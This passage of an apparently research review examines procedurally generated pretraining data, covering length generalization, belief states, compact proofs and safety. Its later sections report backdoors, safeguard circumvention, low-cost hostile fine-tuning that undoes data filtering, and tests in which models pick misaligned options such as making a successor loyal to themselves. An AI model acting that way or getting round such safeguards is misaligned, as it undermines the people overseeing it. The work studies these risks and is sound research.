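B grows with the size of the learner's network and of the smallest network that computes the target, and ρ is a small factor (2 for an alphabet of two symbols). The important term is a(K). A fixed-precision transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Comparing any two such transformers on a string therefore takes a limited number of stages, C, after which the string can reveal no further difference between them. With s symbols in the alphabet, each random symbol advances the comparison with probability at least 1/s. a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K such trials.

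Suppose C is 20 and the alphabet has two symbols.

| Maximum length of the training strings | a(K) | Strings needed, relative to very long ones |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no guarantee |
| 20 | about 0.000001 | 1,048,576 times as many |
| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 times as many |
| 60 | 0.997 | about the same |

Doubling the length from 20 to 40 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of nearly 600,000. In an experiment by Henry and colleagues, using a fixed number of training tokens for fewer but longer strings could also give much better results on strings five times longer. Anyone who designs a generator can apply this, because the maximum string length is a setting.

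The formula is of little use as a guarantee for a real model. C depends on the network, and any bound on C that covers all networks must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format can represent, which is up to 65,536 for a 16-bit format. The result also covers random strings on average, so it allows failures on rare ones.

### Belief states inside the model

Knowing the generator also lets researchers predict what a model should represent internally. The clearest case is a hidden Markov model, a generator that moves at random between a few hidden states and writes a symbol at each move. Predicting the next symbol as accurately as possible requires the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. Together, these probabilities are called the belief state.

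*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a generator that writes 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point updates the belief state as follows.

| Symbols so far | Next symbol is the fixed 0 | Next symbol is the fixed 1 | Next symbol is the random bit |
|---|---|---|---|
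| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, because the random bit is 1 only half of the time. The second 1 shows that the first was the fixed 1, since the fixed 1 never follows a random 1. In general, if η is the belief state and T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of writing x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief state is η · T⁽ˣ⁾, rescaled so that its entries add up to 1.

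For a process with three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. For one such process, Mess3, the points that an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 internal numbers per position to the ideal belief states. The map reproduced the fractal closely, including on sequences they had not used to fit it. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When they instead fitted the map to belief states shuffled among the sequences, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the method.

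The researchers used a second process to test whether the model stores only what it needs to predict the next symbol. This process generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Several of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The model still represented these states differently. Distances between belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between its internal representations, while next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. The full pattern was visible only when the researchers combined all of the model's layers.

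In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) made a more precise prediction about how many dimensions a model uses to track hidden states. They ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so that nothing in the data marked the separate processes. A model can predict this data perfectly either by tracking all combinations of hidden states together, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or by tracking each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The models' internal representations shrank to about 10 dimensions during training, and larger models with enough capacity for all 242 gave similar results.

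When the researchers then made the processes depend on each other, tracking each one separately was no longer accurate, but the models still learned to do that first and used more dimensions only later. The generator determined what information a perfect model needed, but the inductive bias of the network and its training determined which of two ways the models represented it.

Trained models also don't necessarily converge to the ideal. When Farrugia-Roberts continued one of his runs to 100 million steps, the match with the ideal belief states improved at first, then became slightly worse and seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size can't compute these beliefs exactly, so it may settle on a nearby approximation. Although this is a single run, it shows that the ideal derived from the generator can differ from what a trained model computes. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence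 for latent common causes* (2026) adds that an analysis of the ideal learner doesn't predict how a model will generalize to sequences held out of training.

Belief states also appear in language models that were not trained on a known generator. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear maps recovered the belief states from the language models' internal activity with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Overwriting the part of the activity that encodes the belief state with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, while inserting the correct belief did little damage, so the language models apparently use it.

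The researchers had selected processes that the models predicted well, and the smallest model gave weaker results. The models' output was also less impressive than their internal activity. Qwen3.5-9B's output was typically about as accurate as that of a predictor that remembers only the last three to five symbols. Researchers can still examine a model trained on ordinary text in this way if they know which process generated the prompt.

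In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained GPT-style models on context-free grammars with sentences of hundreds of tokens. The sentences are ambiguous in places, so a parser has to keep several analyses of each short stretch and combine them into analyses of longer ones, a technique called dynamic programming. The models learned the grammars accurately. Their internal states contained the grammatical structure, and their attention patterns resembled the flow of information in such a parser. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) notes that this work does not address how a model learns such an algorithm or how much data it needs. The resemblance also does not prove that a model always parses correctly, since it may contain the right information and still use it incorrectly on some inputs.

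### Proofs about trained weights

A proof has to cover every input, including untested ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, produced such proofs for a task in which the model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. They trained 151 transformers with different random seeds, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

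Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The simplest such program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows rapidly with input length. Adding a fifth number to each input would multiply it by 80.

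Working out how the models solve the task made the proofs shorter. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so most of its attention goes to the largest. It then copies what it attends to. Since attention takes weighted averages, the model's output for a mixed input lies between its outputs for simpler ones. A proof therefore needs to check only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. The model is right on any other input if it is right on all the simpler inputs that can be built from that input's numbers.

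Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest, which makes the bounds loose. Suppose one part of the network raises the correct answer's lead by 9 points on some inputs and by 5 on others, while another part lowers it by 6 points on the first kind and by 1 on the second. The correct answer always wins by at least 3 points. But a proof that treats the parts separately has to combine the smallest increase, 5, with the largest decrease, 6, so it must count these inputs as possible failures.

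| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Cost if the vocabulary doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 32 times |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 8 times |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | about 4 times |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | 2 million | 34.9% | about 4 times |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The bounds in the later rows are weaker, even though the models' real accuracy is the same throughout. The worst of the short proofs gave a bound of almost zero.

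Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is that small errors add up. They can describe each of the matrices behind the attention scores by a simple pattern plus a small remainder. In the trained model the remainders mostly cancel out, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so a proof must allow for the worst combination, which is orders of magnitude larger than the real error. A network with dozens of layers has many more places where such errors can add up, and they suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later studies that use the method, and treats it mainly as a way to grade explanations of a model, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

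The known generator makes these proofs possible because it defines the correct answer for every input and gives the exact probability of each input, so "accuracy" has a precise meaning. A proof examines only the finished weights, so it would be equally valid if the weights had been produced some other way. It no longer applies once further training changes the weights. A similar proof for a model of English would first require a formal definition of a correct continuation.

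### Different solutions from the same data

Training data doesn't fully determine what a model learns, so researchers have to study the model as well as the generator. Suppose a generator produces strings of balanced parentheses nested at most 16 deep. One model counts open parentheses without limit, and another has a counter that stops at 16. Both reach the minimum possible loss and make no errors on new strings from the generator, however many are tested. But after 17 opening parentheses and 16 closing ones, the first model allows another closing parenthesis, while the second treats the string as complete. The generator's data can't distinguish the two models, so which one is learned depends on inductive bias.

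Models can also produce the same answers by different methods. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen et al., 2023) works out which attention patterns allow a two-layer transformer to predict k-Dyck brackets perfectly. Under an assumption about the first layer, attention must satisfy a balance condition, which is also sufficient. Patterns that look nothing like a stack, the textbook method for k-Dyck, can satisfy this condition. A stack-like model would be expected to attend from each position to the most recent bracket still open, but trained models typically did not show this pattern. A researcher who sees no stack in one attention head therefore can't conclude that the model has failed to learn the language. Models trained with an extra loss term that pushed them towards balanced attention did better on longer strings.

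Addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2, is another task with a tiny, fully known data set. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on such sums learn different algorithms. Some place the numbers on a circle and add their angles. Others use the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, and some run several procedures in parallel. Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned.

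In these two cases the different solutions mostly agree on the task itself. But in McCoy, Frank and Linzen's experiments with English questions, networks that differed only in their random seed gave different answers in cases the training data left open. The researchers knew every sentence in the training set and the grammar that generated it, but they still had to test each network to find out which rule it followed.

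The 151 transformers that Gross and colleagues studied all found the largest number in the same way, so an explanation worked out on one model held for the rest. Each had one attention head and no other layers, which may have left few other ways to solve the task. The language models in the pre-pretraining experiments have hundreds of heads and therefore more options. A researcher who knows the generator can work out what a perfect model would predict and which inputs to test, but can't tell from the generator alone which algorithm a particular model has learned.

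## Generated data and web text as means of controlling behaviour

A known generator might make a model safer simply by keeping harmful text out of the training data. A program that prints only brackets never prints instructions for a weapon, a slur or a story about a machine that deceives its makers. Anyone can confirm this by reading the program, but there is no equivalent check for a web crawl.

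### The case for generated data

Lee and colleagues see three problems with web text: good text is running out, it contains human biases, and it entangles knowledge with reasoning. They present pre-pretraining as an early prototype of a more radical procedure, in which a developer would pretrain a model entirely on clean generated data, then fine-tune it on a small, curated collection of text to teach it what words mean. Jiang and colleagues also hope to separate knowledge from reasoning. They cite researchers who attribute models' reliance on surface patterns, instead of systematic procedures, to the entanglement of the two.

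Both groups want more efficient models that reason better. Neither argues from safety, and Jiang and colleagues write that their work has no social consequences they feel they must highlight. But a safety argument follows from their premises. The web text that teaches a model to reason also teaches it prejudices, dangerous techniques and what people expect an AI to do. Removing any of this after training rarely works. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a little further training defeats current methods of making a model forget. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports the view that safety training often only suppresses abilities without removing them.

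Removing unwanted material before training is also hard, because filters miss some of it and models can learn from small amounts. GPT-2 was trained on English documents with only occasional French phrases, yet Rathi and Radford recall that its developers could get basic French out of it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) adds that keywords can't separate dangerous science from harmless science, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure.

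Procedurally generated data does not need to be filtered. If a model could learn to reason from such data, it would need web text only for vocabulary and facts, perhaps so little that people could read all of it before training.

### What a safety guarantee requires

This argument offers control over the training data, but a safety guarantee has to cover what the finished system does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components that such a guarantee needs:

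1. **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. **A safety specification**, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. **A verifier**, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Training data are not on the list, so the verifier would apply the same check to a system trained on brackets and one trained on web pages.

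Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind because tests can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. Test results also hold only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

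Knowing the generator could help with some of this, though what follows is inference that nobody has demonstrated. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a rigorous theory of how networks generalize might let testers extend results from a narrow set of inputs to a broader one. The theorems about longer strings, which apply to formal languages, are a small start on such a theory. A training set that people can read in full also rules out a backdoor planted through poisoned data, though not one written directly into the weights.

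A generator describes the inputs a model was trained on, but a guarantee requires a world model, meaning a description of the world in which the system will act. The two descriptions are the same for a model that continues bracket strings or picks the largest of four numbers, but they are very different for an assistant that answers questions from the public, and there the generator contributes almost nothing to the world model.

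### Objections to the argument

In the recipes researchers have tried, nearly all the training data are still text. Lee and colleagues trained on 164 million tokens of automata data before 4 to 98 billion tokens of text, so the generated share was between 0.2% and 4%. Jiang and colleagues recommend 0.1–0.3%. The text can supply whatever the first phase left out. The first phase also gives only weak control over the final model, which loses its skill on the generated data once training on text begins.

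Being able to read a generator's code doesn't guarantee that its data will be harmless. The SET exercise fits in a few lines of code, and there is no sign in them that training on a billion tokens of it would lower a large model's benchmark average by seven points.

Honesty and harmlessness raise a different problem, because nobody knows how to write a generator for them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalize, despite some theoretical proposals. One could write a program that generates a small world, such as ten boxes with a key in one of them, and prints only true sentences about it. A model trained on the output would learn to keep later sentences consistent with earlier ones. It would get no practice in honesty, which means not asserting what one believes to be false, even when a lie would be useful.

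The argument also lacks direct evidence. No study of pre-pretraining appears to have measured whether the resulting models deceive, refuse dangerous requests or repeat human prejudices. Lee and colleagues tested perplexity, mathematics, programming and puzzles, and Stern and colleagues tested loss, grammar and general benchmarks. Training first on brackets or automata could make a model safer, less safe or neither. Finding out would take fairly little compute, since Yamaguchi and colleagues have already trained pairs of models with up to 7 billion weights that differ only in the bracket phase. Researchers could give both models in a pair the same safety training and run existing safety tests on them.

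### Filtering hazardous topics out of the text

The evidence for changing the text itself is much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them ignorant of topics related to biological weapons. They measured knowledge with a relatively harmless proxy, WMDP-Bio, which is a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology.

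O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data in two stages. The first kept any document containing fewer than two keywords from a list, which was over 90% of the corpus. In the second, a small classifier checked the other documents and removed those it rated as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, about 8% of the main corpus.

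A model could beat chance on the original questions without the relevant knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and blind guessing 25%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no overall decline.

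The filtered models also resisted hostile fine-tuning, withstanding up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have struggled to find safeguards that survive more than a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues had added to an unfiltered model after training.

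A model can still use information in its prompt that was filtered out of its training data. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter removed. Generated data would have the same weakness and might make it slightly worse, though nobody has tested this. The best-supported effect of pre-pretraining is better retrieval from earlier text, which is the skill a model needs to use such a passage.

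Later studies agree that filtering works, but they differ on how long it lasts. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as their proxy and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. The token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

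Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that read protein sequences. Performance on viral proteins fell, with larger drops in larger models, but further training on the removed families restored it for at most about $80 of computing. They estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' safeguard would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text. That condition matters because the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

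Two newer methods add to or replace deletion. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at medical text. An attacker who wants a billion-weight model to match an unfiltered one then needs over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. *Mark, Don't Erase* keeps the hazardous sentences but puts a marker in front of each, then trains the model to use that knowledge only when the marker is present and to refuse otherwise.

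These figures weaken the case for a first phase of training on generated data. The 305 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning amount to less than 0.06% of the tokens O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on. If so little text can restore the knowledge a filter removed, then keeping that knowledge out of a model requires nearly all of its training text to be clean. Training on bracket sequences first does not remove anything from the unfiltered text that follows.

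O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents. It seems not to work for tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. They point to two studies in which models trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. Generated data should have the same limit, since they can leave out facts but contain no examples of good behaviour.

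### Changing what the text says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to shape a model's behaviour directly by changing what its training text said about AI. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines will behave treacherously when told that it is an AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, which excluded about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus roughly 1% model-written documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

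The test consists of 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
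| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence. For each scenario in the middle column, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents on similar situations, so the models had been trained on material close to that part of the test. They generated none for the last column, where the figure fell from 40% to 6%. After identical chat and safety training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time on the first set of scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, its average on seven general benchmarks was four points lower, and its score on school science questions was 74% rather than 85%.

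A choice between two written options shows what the model predicts an AI would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do with real tools and a long task. Each condition was trained only once. The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

Tice and colleagues chose the moral of every document they added, but could not have predicted one odd result from the data. Before chat and safety training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved worst of the four. Afterwards it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a tendency may be easier to train away if the model has already seen many examples of it.

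In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the training documents, judging each document by a written constitution, and inserted the comments into the documents. The comments made up about 0.5% of the tokens. In one version they appeared throughout pretraining, and in another only in the final stage. The models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens.

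The model trained with comments throughout chose the risky option in a set of moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without comments, but adding comments only at the end of training gave no improvement. Tice and colleagues, however, found that additions confined to the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. The results may conflict because Tice and colleagues' documents describe situations much like their test scenarios, whereas nothing in Minder and colleagues' training targeted the dilemmas. The two studies agree better on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying with harmful requests, since late comments worked at least as well as comments throughout training.

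In the method Minder and colleagues call alignment "from token zero", the comments continued throughout training. The design is therefore closer to mixing generated data into every batch than to pre-pretraining, and the name doesn't mean that a short phase at the start has a lasting effect.

The gains depended on scale and on later training. At 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, comments throughout improved the dilemma score by only about 2 points, so a small pilot study would have missed most of the effect. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the models' values and raised their compliance with harmful requests in one test from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding back 5% safety examples reversed most of these changes.

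Both studies steer a model with data generated by a language model, so nobody can read the generator's rules or list everything it might write. Screening the output is an imperfect substitute, because data that pass a safety screen may still make a model misaligned. The data with the best record of shaping behaviour therefore lack the readable rules and predictable range of outputs that make procedural data attractive.

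### The trade-off by share of generated data

How much a developer could guarantee about a model's behaviour depends on what share of the text is replaced with procedural data. The table compares three such shares and marks which entries are based on measurements.

| Share of procedural data | What the developer could guarantee | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | what that 1% contains, but nothing about the finished model (inference) | none that benchmarks detect (measured) |
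| 50% | the same, with half as much text left to check (inference) | at least as much as from halving the compute (inference) |
| 100% | that the model learned no facts about the world in training (inference) | English and almost all knowledge (measured on small models) |

Making 1% of the training data generated does almost no harm, since the models in Stern and colleagues' longest run matched the baseline on 22 benchmark tasks. At 5%, the loss on text was slightly higher. When text was scarce, going from 5% to 10% did little further harm. But the remaining 90–99% of the data still determines what the model knows and whom it imitates.

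Nobody seems to have measured an even split, so the cost has to come from extrapolation. If the procedural half contributes nothing, as the runs at 5% suggest, the model is left with half its compute for text. On the scaling curve of Stern and colleagues' baseline, that would raise the loss at their smallest budget from 0.9794 to

0.9794 × 0.5^(−0.054) ≈ 1.017 bits per byte

The true figure could be higher, since long bracket phases made Hu and colleagues' models worse. It could also be lower if mixing the data in throughout training works better than putting it first.

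The gain in safety would be small. Halving a corpus of 50 billion tokens leaves 25 billion, or about 19 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 1.25 million hours to read them, or over 600 working years. Developers would still depend on filters that make the same errors as before.

Lee and colleagues' plan needs a far smaller corpus. Reading 50 million tokens would take about 2,500 hours, so ten people could finish in six or seven weeks. Stern and colleagues found that an extra procedural phase does help at this scale, but the resulting models can do very little. On the same 22 tasks, where guessing scores zero, a model trained on 50 million tokens of text scored 2.4%, and one trained on brackets first scored 3.2%. The model trained on 50 billion tokens scored 26.3%.

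Stern and colleagues' experiments suggest that a developer with a small, carefully checked corpus can also make better use of spare compute by training on the same text again. Repetition is just as safe because it adds no unchecked material. A test of the plan should therefore start at the point where further passes no longer help.

A developer who trains a model only on the output of random programs can guarantee that it won't reveal a dangerous fact unless its input supplies it. But the model would lack most of what people want from a language model, since even the self-play models predicted English far worse than models trained on text. The developer also couldn't guarantee the model's behaviour, because models with identical training data can learn different rules, and proofs about trained weights cover only tiny networks.

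The trade-off looks much better for tables, because each new table supplies most of the information a model needs. Training on generated tables also means that TabPFN cannot have memorized any real patient's or customer's records, though this guarantee ends if anyone trains it further on real tables.
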